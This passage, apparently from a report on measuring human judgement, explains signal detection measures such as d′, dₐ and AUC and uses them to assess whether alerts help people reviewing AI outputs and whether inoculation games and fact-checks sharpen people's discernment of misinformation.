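As the banner example showed, the hit rate and the percentage of correct decisions both change when only the criterion moves. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate has the same fault, even though a reviewer who rejects everything scores zero on it.

A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and an over-strict criterion of +1 would reject 40% of faulty outputs and 4% of sound ones, a difference of 0.36. A warning that moved the criterion to 0 would change the rates to 77% and 23% and raise the difference to 0.55. An evaluator would then report a large improvement, although the reviewer tells good outputs from bad no better than before. A stronger warning that moved the criterion to −1 would return the difference to 0.36, and the evaluator would report no effect. If half the outputs are faulty, accuracy rises from 68% to 77% with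 the first warning but is 68% again with the stronger one.

A warning that makes a reviewer more suspicious of everything can seem to have worked mainly on the faulty outputs, because the ROC curve is bent. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, point out that comparing the change in the hit rate with the change in the false-alarm rate assumes the curve is straight. The curve is steep at its strict end, so a slightly more suspicious reviewer gains many hits with few extra false alarms. For example, moving the criterion from +1 to +0.5 raises the hit rate from 40% to 60% but the false-alarm rate only from 4% to 11%.

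### Average ratings have the same problem

In research on misinformation, participants often rate how reliable a headline seems on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers then subtract the average rating of false headlines from the average rating of true ones and call the result "discernment". Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that this number depends heavily on how people use the scale. They modelled raters to whom true headlines always seem, on average, one standard deviation more reliable than false ones, and changed only the six cut-offs that divide the seven ratings.

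| How the raters use the scale | Average for true headlines | Average for false headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven points, evenly spaced | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Evenly spaced, but reluctant to give high ratings | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

A preference for extreme ratings more than doubles the score without any change in discernment. The area under the ROC curve varied by only 0.019 across the three patterns, because it depends only on the order of the ratings, not their values. When Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he had to lower his average essay mark from about 70% to about 62%, although his opinion of the essays had not changed. According to Higham and colleagues, mistaking a change in rating for a change in judgement accounts for at least one reported success of a game that trains people to spot fake news.

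### When d′ itself moves

The usual remedy is to calculate d′, but this works only if the curves for faulty and sound items are equally wide. Suppose that faults range from obvious to barely visible, so that the faulty curve is about 1.7 times as wide as the sound one, and that its centre is two standard deviations higher, measured on the sound curve. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs will catch 67% of the faults, which gives a d′ of 1.71. If the reviewer becomes more suspicious and rejects 30% of sound outputs, they will catch 81% of the faults, but d′ will fall to 1.41. An experimenter relying on d′ would conclude that suspicion had made the reviewer less perceptive, even though the curves hadn't moved.

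Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested whether this happens to professionals. They asked 31 airport security officers to search 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item such as a gun, knife or bomb. In two blocks, the officers worked as they would at a checkpoint. In the other two, they were told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Ten officers hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so Sterchi and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The table gives the averages for the remaining 21.

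| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items familiar from training, working as usual | 79% | 9% | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Items familiar from training, told to be stricter | 90% | 25% | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New items, working as usual | 58% | 9% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New items, told to be stricter | 71% | 25% | 1.27 | 1.19 |

The instruction lowered d′ for both kinds of item. It also lowered A′, a popular estimate of the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates, which takes for granted that the curve is symmetrical. The last column is a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths:

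dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the curve for sound outputs divided by the width of the curve for faulty ones. If the widths are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues set s to 0.6, a value from earlier baggage experiments, and found no significant change in dₐ.

Telling the officers to be strict could have changed how they searched as well as how they decided. Their average time to correctly clear a harmless bag did rise, from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds. But eye-tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited item about as often under both instructions, in roughly 70 to 75% of the bags that contained one. The extra time should have made them more sensitive, so it can't explain why d′ fell.

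With only 21 people, the lack of a significant change in dₐ is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. A larger study in the same paper measured the widths more directly. In it, 124 officers gave a verdict on each bag and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5, without being told to change their criterion. The ratings gave nine points on each officer's ROC curve, and the average s was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.60), far below the value of 1 that d′ requires. Sterchi and colleagues suggest that prohibited items vary widely in how recognisable they are, which would widen the faulty curve. Faults in AI outputs also vary in this way, from an invented court case to a misplaced minus sign, so reviewers of AI may well have unequal curves too.

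Sterchi and colleagues advise looking at the hit rate and false-alarm rate before calculating anything else. If hits go up and false alarms go down, discrimination has improved, whatever the shape of the curves. The analyst needs a measure of sensitivity only when both rates move in the same direction, and they then recommend calculating dₐ twice, with s at 0.5 and at 1. The office reviewer's results show why both are needed: the banner left d′ at 1.5, but with s at 0.5 the same hit and false-alarm rates give a dₐ that rises from 1.42 to 1.74. So d′ can stay constant despite a real improvement, or fall without any loss of skill. If the two values of s lead to opposite conclusions, the hit and false-alarm rates alone can't show whether discrimination has improved.

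Confidence ratings can settle it, because they let the researcher estimate s or measure the area under the curve without assuming a shape. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compared methods for analysing such ratings and found that area measures were the most consistent for both sensitivity and bias. However, the area comes out too low when the curve has few points, because the usual calculation joins them with straight lines. Using ratings also assumes that people would reject an output they call "probably sound" if they became stricter. Sterchi and colleagues leave open how reliably confidence predicts such shifts.

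### Perfect scores and small samples

A reviewer who catches all ten faults in a test has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The common fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of faulty items and the number of sound items. Ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The correction makes d′ finite, but the highest possible score then depends on the number of items in the test. A perfect reviewer scores 3.4 on ten faulty and ten sound outputs, and 5.2 on a hundred of each.

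The correction also pulls rates from small groups of items further towards 50% than rates from large groups. Catching 4 faults out of 5 becomes a hit rate of 75%, while catching 40 out of 50 becomes 79%. This affects comparisons between flagged and unflagged outputs, because a good detector flags few sound outputs and leaves few faulty ones unflagged.

A test that is too easy can hide differences that no correction can recover. If reviewers catch 98% of the faults unaided, an alert can hardly raise the hit rate, so a lack of improvement is little evidence of how the alert would work on harder material. Tests in which language models act as the overseers have the same ceiling problem.

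Pooling everyone's answers avoids perfect scores but creates another error. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 1.5, but one has a criterion of +1 and the other −1. Their combined hit rate is 68% and their combined false-alarm rate is 32%, which gives a d′ of only 0.94. If a warning only brought both reviewers to the same criterion, the pooled d′ would rise to 1.5 and the warning would seem to have sharpened their judgement.

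A hierarchical model is usually better. It estimates every reviewer's d′ and criterion together, assuming that reviewers vary around a group average, and pulls the noisiest estimates furthest towards that average. A perfect score on ten items then counts as evidence of a high but uncertain d′, with no need to add half a hit. The model can also allow for some outputs being harder than others, so a few odd items don't decide the result. It still needs enough data, and when almost every reviewer has a perfect or near-perfect score, its estimates depend mostly on its assumptions.

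Small samples also make "no significant change in d′" easy to misread as "no change". Suppose 30 reviewers with a d′ of 1.5 each judge 20 faulty and 20 sound outputs with an alert, and the same number without one. Even if the alert helps everyone equally, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.23 on either side of the average change. The experiment would fail to detect a true gain of 0.2 more than half the time. An employer would value a gain of that size. In the office with 1,000 outputs a month, it would mean catching one or two more faults and rejecting about 27 fewer sound outputs.

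It is better to decide in advance what size of change would matter, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Another method is the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report two non-significant comparisons, with p-values of 0.36 and 0.07. The Bayes factors were 0.17, which they count as moderate evidence of no change, and 0.48, which is barely evidence either way. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the analyst thought likely beforehand, so the confidence interval is worth reporting as well.

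### What a lower criterion can mean

If a warning lowers c and leaves sensitivity unchanged, reviewers may be demanding less evidence before they reject an output, or every output, faulty or sound, may look more wrong to them while their cut-off stays still. The first reading is more natural, but both changes affect the hit rate and false-alarm rate in exactly the same way, because c measures only the distance between the cut-off and the midpoint of the two curves.

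Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, demonstrate this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. They simulated observers who judged whether lines were long or short. The tails changed the apparent length of each line by about 13%. This changed c but not d′, even though the observers' cut-off between "short" and "long" stayed at 6 centimetres.

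Modirrousta-Galian and Higham make the same point about training against misinformation. Trainees may become less willing to call any news reliable, or they may learn to notice emotive and polarising language, which also appears in real news, so that all news seems less trustworthy. Someone reviewing AI outputs who has learned that chatbots write with unwarranted confidence could likewise start to see it in every output. An employer who wants to undo the change needs to know which kind it is. Telling reviewers how rare faults are may correct a cut-off that has become too strict, but reviewers who have learned to treat a harmless style as a sign of error need examples of sound work in that style.

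Researchers have tried to use response times and confidence to tell a change in perception from a change in standards. One approach uses the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time until it reaches the boundary for one answer or the other. In this model, a change in standards moves a person's starting point closer to one boundary, while a change in perception makes the evidence they gather lean towards it. Another idea is that only a change in perception should move the point at which people feel least sure.

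In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev tested both supposed signs of altered perception. In three experiments, 85 people saw a clearly printed number and guessed whether it came from a group averaging 120 or one averaging 140. Beforehand, a cue told them that one group was more likely or paid better. The cues could not make "138" look like a different number, yet they produced both signs. In one experiment, the number that people were least confident about ranged from 109 to 144 depending on which group the cue favoured. Chen and Rahnev think the absence of a shift in confidence is still good evidence against a change in perception, but a shift does not prove that perception changed.

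For simple images, asking people to reproduce what they saw works better. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023) found that the Müller-Lyer illusion altered the lines people drew from memory, while changes in base rates and pay-offs altered only their verdicts. But *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) found that base rates and pay-offs also affected reproductions of very faint patterns, and the researchers needed computer models to separate the causes. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) acknowledges that we can't be certain any measure captures experience alone.

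Reviewers can't redraw a legal summary to show how wrong it looked, so the closest equivalent may be to ask them to mark the exact passage they object to and say why. If a warning leads them to mark more passages in sound outputs, they are probably seeing more faults everywhere. If they reject more outputs but mark no more passages, they probably need less evidence to reject one. Chen and Rahnev describe another option, which is to compare a cue shown before the item with the same cue shown afterwards. An alert that appears only after the reviewer has read the output can't have changed how they read it.

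### A test an oversight team could run

To test its alerts, a company needs outputs whose faults it already knows. It can take outputs that experts have checked and make a second version of each with one fault added. Each reviewer sees only one version of each output, so across the team the faulty and sound outputs differ only in the fault. This avoids a problem that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found in one misinformation experiment, where the true headlines were obviously reliable and the false ones were ambiguous. A warning could change opinions only about the false headlines, and that change looked like better discernment.

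Experimenters should add the faults by hand or with a script. Peh and colleagues found that the language model in their tests refused in all five attempts to state a falsehood about the user's materials. It sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. They therefore used code to insert errors into the model's finished replies, choosing types common in machine-written summaries, such as unsupported additions and missing facts.

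Each reviewer first judges 40 outputs without any alerts, to establish a baseline. The company then divides the reviewers at random into three groups, and everyone judges another 100 outputs, half of them faulty:

- One group sees no flags.
- Another sees informative flags, on 40 of the 50 faulty outputs and 10 of the 50 sound ones.
- The last sees random flags, on 25 of the faulty outputs and 25 of the sound ones.

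Both groups with flags see 50 flags and are told that flags can be wrong. The random flags look just like the informative ones but carry no information, so any effect they have must come from how people react to being alerted. In both groups, some faulty outputs and some sound ones are flagged while others are not, so the experiment can measure within-alert sensitivity. At least a week later, all three groups judge 40 new outputs without flags. The outputs should rotate between stages and groups so that the effect of an easy batch isn't mistaken for an effect of the alerts.

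Reviewers should know from the start that half the outputs are faulty. Otherwise they will discover it during the experiment, and that alone will make them more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this effect may have distorted some experiments on misinformation. Reviewers give each output one of six ratings from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty", with the line between accepting and rejecting in the middle. With 30 reviewers in each group, and a standard deviation of 0.4 in true d′ between people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ between two groups would be about ±0.25. That is precise enough to detect the gain of 0.56 that ideal use of a flag produced in the earlier example, but not a gain of 0.2.

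The table shows how to read the main results, each in comparison with the group that saw no flags.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Informative flags raise team sensitivity but not within-alert sensitivity | Reviewers adjust their threshold to the flags but read no better |
| Random flags raise within-alert sensitivity | Being alerted makes reviewers read more carefully |
| Only informative flags raise within-alert sensitivity | Reviewers learn from accurate flags what faults look like, or put their effort where it is most useful |
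| Random flags lead to more rejections of flagged outputs, and team sensitivity falls | Reviewers respond to flags whether or not they are any good |
| Rejections rise among flagged and unflagged outputs alike, and sensitivity stays the same | The flags have made reviewers more suspicious in general |
| Within-alert sensitivity falls among unflagged outputs | Reviewers skim outputs that have no flag |

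A fall in sensitivity among flagged outputs is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be deferring to the flag rather than judging less well. If a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 rejects 30% of flagged outputs without thinking and judges the rest as well as ever, their measured d′ among flagged outputs will be 1.1. Reading times help distinguish the two explanations, because a reviewer who defers to the flag doesn't need to read the output and will probably decide quickly.

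The informative flags in this test are simulated, so the company can spread them evenly over obvious and subtle faults. A real detector will probably flag obvious faults more often, and reviewers would then do better on flagged outputs even if the flags didn't help them. The company can check for this by taking the ratings from the group that saw no flags and sorting them by whether the detector would have flagged each output. If that group does just as well on the outputs that would have been flagged, the flags have not improved reviewers' judgement.

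The later test without flags shows which effects of the flags last. Peh and colleagues use a similar step, switching the AI off after people submit their work and then asking them about it. They distinguish what people can do with a tool from what they retain without it. If reviewers who had informative flags have a higher d′ than those who never saw any, they have learned something about faults. A lower d′ suggests that they had come to rely on the flags and lost practice. If d′ is the same but c is lower, they are still more suspicious but no better at telling good outputs from bad.

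Reviewers won't use the same criterion in such a test as they do at work, because half the test outputs are faulty, compared with perhaps 5% of real ones. The company can measure the criterion they use at work by adding known faults to the ordinary workload, few enough to leave the base rate almost unchanged, and having experts recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accept and reject. If one output in every hundred is a planted fault, a reviewer who handles 1,000 a month would see only ten, so a usable estimate would require data from the whole team or from several months.

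## Do general warnings and training against misinformation sharpen judgement?

Research on misinformation is useful for studying the effects of general warnings and training, because fact-checkers have already sorted many headlines into true and false. False headlines are the faults here, so rejecting one is a hit and rejecting a true headline is a false alarm.

### How people judge news without help

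People can tell true news from false fairly well without being warned. Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 results. The average gap was 1.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22).

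Pfänder and Altay also compared people's errors on true and false news. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave true news an average accuracy rating of 0.60, which is 0.40 below the perfect score of 1, and false news 0.36, which is 0.36 above the perfect score of 0. In the full analysis, the error was larger for true news by 0.32 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.39). They call this a scepticism bias and conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news.

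The size of the bias depends on how researchers ask the question. It averaged 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, 0.22 in studies with a yes-or-no answer and practically zero in studies with a seven-point scale, so 0.32 is not a fixed feature of human judgement. The bias also depends on whether a headline suits the participant's political views. It was 0.58 for headlines that went against those views and −0.20 (not significantly different from zero) for headlines that suited them. People told true from false about equally well in both cases, so political loyalty seems to move the criterion, as the banner does in the office example.

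Even a reader with a neutral criterion may be too suspicious of everyday news, because most of the news that people come across is true. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 1.1 and a c of 0 sees 1,000 headlines, of which 50 are false. If a warning lowers c by 0.1 standard deviations, the reader will reject about 2 more false headlines and 33 more true ones.

### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

Clayton and colleagues found in 2020 that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A larger online experiment in autumn 2022, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, tested whether other common remedies have the same side effect. Most participants first saw a mock Facebook page with two posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone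 then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a scale of 1 to 4.

The researchers tested each remedy in its usual form and in a form they redesigned to cause less distrust. The usual fact-check names the politician or outlet behind a false claim, while the redesigned one focuses on the claim. The redesigned tips explain how to spot partisan bias instead of misinformation. The redesigned news coverage adds that misinformation is less widespread than people think. The table shows how much each version changed the average accuracy rating compared with the control group, in points on the four-point scale. A dash means no significant change.

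| Remedy | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming the source | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check about the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on misinformation | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on partisan bias | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News coverage without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| News coverage with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

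News coverage without context lowered Americans' belief in true and false claims by almost the same amount. The tips on partisan bias lowered belief only in true claims. The fact-checks did best, affecting belief in false claims much more than belief in true ones. The redesigned versions were mostly no better than the usual ones. None of the remedies had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. All the effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later.

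The researchers also subtracted each person's average rating of the false claims from their average rating of the true ones. In the United States, only the two fact-checks increased this difference, and in Poland, news coverage without context reduced it. The difference depends partly on how people use the rating scale, and five claims per person are too few to estimate anyone's d′ well. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that these remedies make people doubt true claims than it does about how they affect people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

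### A game that teaches the tricks

Psychological inoculation combines a warning that someone may try to mislead you with a refutation given in advance, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. Some versions deal with a particular false claim, while others teach the techniques behind many false claims, such as emotional manipulation and conspiracy theories, in the hope that people will recognise them anywhere.

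The best-known version is Bad News, a free browser game developed by the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. The player spends about 15 minutes as a producer of fake news, trying to win followers without losing credibility, and learns six techniques, including impersonating people, discrediting opponents and trolling. People have played it more than a million times. A similar game, Go Viral!, takes about five minutes and covers three techniques used in misinformation about COVID-19. The British government and the World Health Organization have supported it.

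In the first experiments on games that teach people to spot misinformation, players rated headlines before and after playing. They rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards, and the developers concluded that the games worked. But players would also give false headlines lower ratings if they had come to distrust all news. Some of the analyses left out the true headlines, which are needed to tell better judgement from general distrust.

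Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five papers by the developers' group. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve and suspicion by an index called B″D. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the index is

B″D = [H × F − (1 − H) × (1 − F)] / [H × F + (1 − H) × (1 − F)]

It is 0 for a neutral judge and reaches 1 for someone who rejects everything. They calculated it at each cut-off on the rating scale and averaged the results. The table covers people who played one of the games between their two sets of ratings.

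| Original experiment | People | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bad News, 2020, headline set A | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, 2020, headline set B | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Bad News, 2021, experiment 1 | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
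| Bad News, 2021, experiment 2 | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, study 1 | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, study 2 | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Suspicion rose significantly in every row except headline set B. Discrimination rose significantly only in the 2019 experiment and the two studies of Go Viral!, and there are reasons to doubt even those gains. The first Go Viral! study had no control group, and in the second, the AUC also rose in the control group, from 0.84 to 0.86.

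The 2019 experiment had the mismatch described earlier, with obviously reliable true headlines and ambiguous false ones. The true ones, such as Donald Trump's wish to build a wall on the Mexican border, had an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 before anyone had played. The researchers made up the false ones, such as a delay to the television series *Game of Thrones* over a salary dispute. One of the 2020 experiments paired such made-up headlines with obscure true ones, such as the Super Bowl's television ratings hitting a ten-year low. In that experiment, people doubted true and false headlines alike after playing.

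Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games do not make players better at telling true headlines from false ones when the two sets are comparable, but the data are weaker than that conclusion suggests. The 2020 experiment with 96 players used only three true headlines, so each player's AUC was a rough estimate. The average gain was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04. The true gain could therefore be as large as about 0.06, which would be well worth having.

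### Two attempts to repeat the result

New experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated one of the 2020 experiments. They used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones, and compared 180 people who played Bad News with 173 who played Tetris.

All four teams found that Bad News lowered belief in false tweets, as the developers had reported. But it lowered belief in true tweets almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false ones. The AUC did not change, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference between the two groups by about eight to one. One team saw a clearly larger drop for false tweets, but this pattern disappeared when Graham and colleagues combined the teams' results. The participants were mostly young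 students. Three quarters of the tweets were false, so some extra suspicion was the right response to this test.

An experiment in India had seemed to be the exception. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people from Indian universities and found that they were much better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing the game, by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality, but half saw the two sets in the opposite order.

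The improvement disappeared. The rise in suspicion also disappeared, except among people who saw the headlines in the original order. This suggests the order of the headlines, not the game, produced much of the apparent change in this experiment, including the rise in suspicion that critics of the game would have expected. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.10. Each test also contained only two true headlines.

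### Larger analyses reach opposite answers

The developers' side has since replied with far more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) used a hierarchical model to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, covering short videos as well as games. Both kinds of training consistently improved discrimination, and neither made people more suspicious in general.

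Van der Linden co-wrote the paper, and all 33 experiments come from the developers' extended research group. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford praises the paper for its open data, open code and preregistration. But he points out that combining 33 experiments doesn't remove a flaw they all share. If the false items all had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, for instance, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news.

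Stafford also counts the three-country experiment as independent evidence against inoculation, but it tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage, not inoculation. The Canadian replication is better evidence for his point because its authors are on neither side of the debate.

Another large analysis found no benefit from inoculation. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including treatments that no experiment has tested side by side. "Prebunking" means any measure that people receive before they see the misinformation. The table shows each measure's estimated effect on d′ and c compared with no treatment, with 95% intervals. A negative change in c means more suspicion.

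| Measure | People who received it | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | +0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Feedback | 57 | +0.15 (−0.21 to 0.51) | −0.21 (−0.53 to 0.09) |
| Media-literacy training | 5,015 | +0.08 (−0.002 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.16 to −0.05) |
| Writing a letter of advice to an older person | 1,458 | +0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) |
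| Reminders to think about accuracy | 1,150 | +0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Teaching people about their biases | 377 | +0.02 (−0.18 to 0.21) | −0.04 (−0.32 to 0.25) |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | −0.10 (−0.21 to −0.01) |

Only payment clearly improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and it did so without making them more suspicious. People can apparently judge headlines better than they usually do if they have a reason to try. Payment also rewards accepting true headlines as much as rejecting false ones, whereas a warning draws attention only to the false ones. However, some paid participants in online experiments may have looked up the answers.

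Media-literacy training is more likely to have improved judgement slightly than not at all, since the interval for its effect only just includes zero. It also made people more suspicious, lowering c by 0.11. That is slightly more than the shift in the earlier example with 1,000 headlines, where the reader rejected about 20 more true headlines for every extra false one.

The abstract of *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* adds that discrimination improved three to four weeks after the intervention. It is doubtful that the training was responsible, because the supplement shows that the control groups improved too. Four weeks on, inoculated people had lost about 0.22 of d′ relative to the controls.

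### Why the analyses disagree

Small gains can be real even if most single experiments fail to detect them. Four of the game experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed had their own control group. In each, the players' AUC either improved slightly more than the controls' or held steady while the controls' fell. The advantage was only 0.01 to 0.03, equivalent to about 0.05 to 0.15 in d′. An experiment with 50 or 150 players can't reliably detect a gain of that size, but an analysis of 37,025 people can. The interval for inoculation in the network meta-analysis is also consistent with a gain of up to 0.14.

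The analyses also cover different people. The main network analysis included only 729 people who had received inoculation. It excluded people who chose the midpoint of a scale with an odd number of points, since that answer counts as neither "true" nor "false". This removed 28% of its participants overall. The rule probably affected inoculation most, because experiments on Bad News usually use a seven-point scale. The remaining participants had never chosen the midpoint, and they may respond to training differently from those excluded.

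The choice of test items probably matters more. The game's developers often wrote the false items themselves to illustrate the techniques it teaches. One experiment, for example, had 18 false tweets, three for each technique. People who have just learned the techniques should spot such tweets more easily, so their discrimination on this test really does improve. Learning the techniques helps them judge other news only if false stories use those techniques much more often than true ones do.

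People must also apply what they have learned without being prompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculated people recognise manipulation techniques better when researchers ask about them directly. They tested whether people also notice the techniques unprompted, in conditions closer to ordinary browsing, and found that the training had limited effect.

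The disagreement about suspicion may come partly from how researchers define bias. Suppose training makes false headlines look more false and leaves true headlines unchanged. If this raises a person's d′ from 1 to 1.2, their c falls from 0 to −0.1. The change in c looks like extra suspicion, but the person trusts true headlines as much as before. Their c changes only because it is measured from the midpoint between the curves for true and false headlines, which has moved. B″D would rise for the same reason, while a cut-off measured from the true headlines alone would not change.

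A rise in B″D therefore doesn't prove that people have come to doubt true news, so it is safer to look directly at the ratings of true news. In the Canadian replication, those ratings fell by half a standard deviation, which changes in definition can't explain.

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combined 40 studies with 85,373 participants, more than twice as many as Simchon and colleagues had. But its main outcomes were how credible people found misleading content and how likely they were to share it. Both would improve if people simply distrusted everything, so without true items for comparison, even a sample this large can't show whether people got better at telling true from false.

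Games and videos probably do sharpen judgement a little, mainly for material that resembles the training. They also often make people more suspicious of true news, and the independent evidence for that effect is stronger than for better discrimination. A larger comparison by researchers outside the dispute is under way. It is planned in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) and will use the original data to estimate the effects of many measures on d′ and c separately. By June 2025 the project had processed 13 experiments, mostly on labels and media literacy. Pfänder and Altay (2025) still considered it unclear, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, whether such measures help people discriminate or just make them more sceptical.

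### Does practice with feedback work better?

In principle, people should learn more from sorting true and false examples and finding out which answers were right. Leder and colleagues (2024), whose results appear in Seabrooke and colleagues' review, tested this by adding such exercises to the game Bad News. In their experiment with 2,558 people, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations among those who did the exercises and fell by a non-significant 0.05 among those who only played the game. The exercises made more difference to suspicion, which rose by 0.16 standard deviations with them and by 0.35 without them.

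Two further experiments by Leder and colleagues had no control group. One, with 419 people, found no significant change in discrimination or suspicion. In the other, with 882 people, discrimination rose by 0.19 standard deviations and people became slightly less suspicious.

In an earlier experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues also review, 282 American participants either practised telling true from fake news, with or without game elements, or played Bad News, or did nothing. The groups did not differ detectably in how well they then told true headlines from fake ones. Only 57 people in the network meta-analysis's main analysis had received feedback alone, too few to settle whether it helps. The evidence for feedback is therefore promising but limited, and its clearest benefit so far is limiting the suspicion that the game creates.

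An invented example shows why feedback might raise d′ when a warning does not. Suppose a reader starts with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, which gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. A course teaches the reader that emotional language, which they had not paid attention to before, is a sign of fake news. Such language appears in 60% of false headlines and 40% of true ones.

If the reader applies the lesson so strongly that every emotional headline now looks two standard deviations more suspicious, the hit rate rises to 87%, but the false-alarm rate also rises, to 56%, and d′ is still 1.0. The course would seem a great success if we looked only at the hit rate. The reader has learned a real difference between true and false headlines, but gives it so much weight that the benefit disappears.

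Feedback can correct this mistake. A reader who rejects emotional headlines and repeatedly finds out that many of them are true will learn to give the sign less weight. The best weight in this example is about 0.8 standard deviations, which raises d′ to 1.08. A course that shows only fake examples can't teach the right weight, because the reader never sees how often the same sign appears in true news. Feedback also shows people how common false items are, so it can move the criterion in either direction.

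The example also suggests why the gains from feedback have been so small, since even perfect use of the sign adds only 0.08 to d′. Stafford mentions doubts about whether any surface features reliably mark misinformation. If none do, even practice with good feedback can't help much. Correcting people's beliefs one claim at a time may not teach a general skill either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI system lowered people's belief in false claims without making them better at judging new claims.

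Training for people who review AI outputs should therefore include plenty of good outputs and focus on warning signs that rarely appear in them. For example, a citation to a court case that doesn't exist is a much better sign of a fault than a confident tone, and a reviewer can look the case up.

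## Do labels on particular claims do better than general warnings?

A label gives readers information about a particular headline, so in theory it can help them tell true headlines from false ones where a general warning can't. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of message in one experiment.

### A warning and a tag side by side

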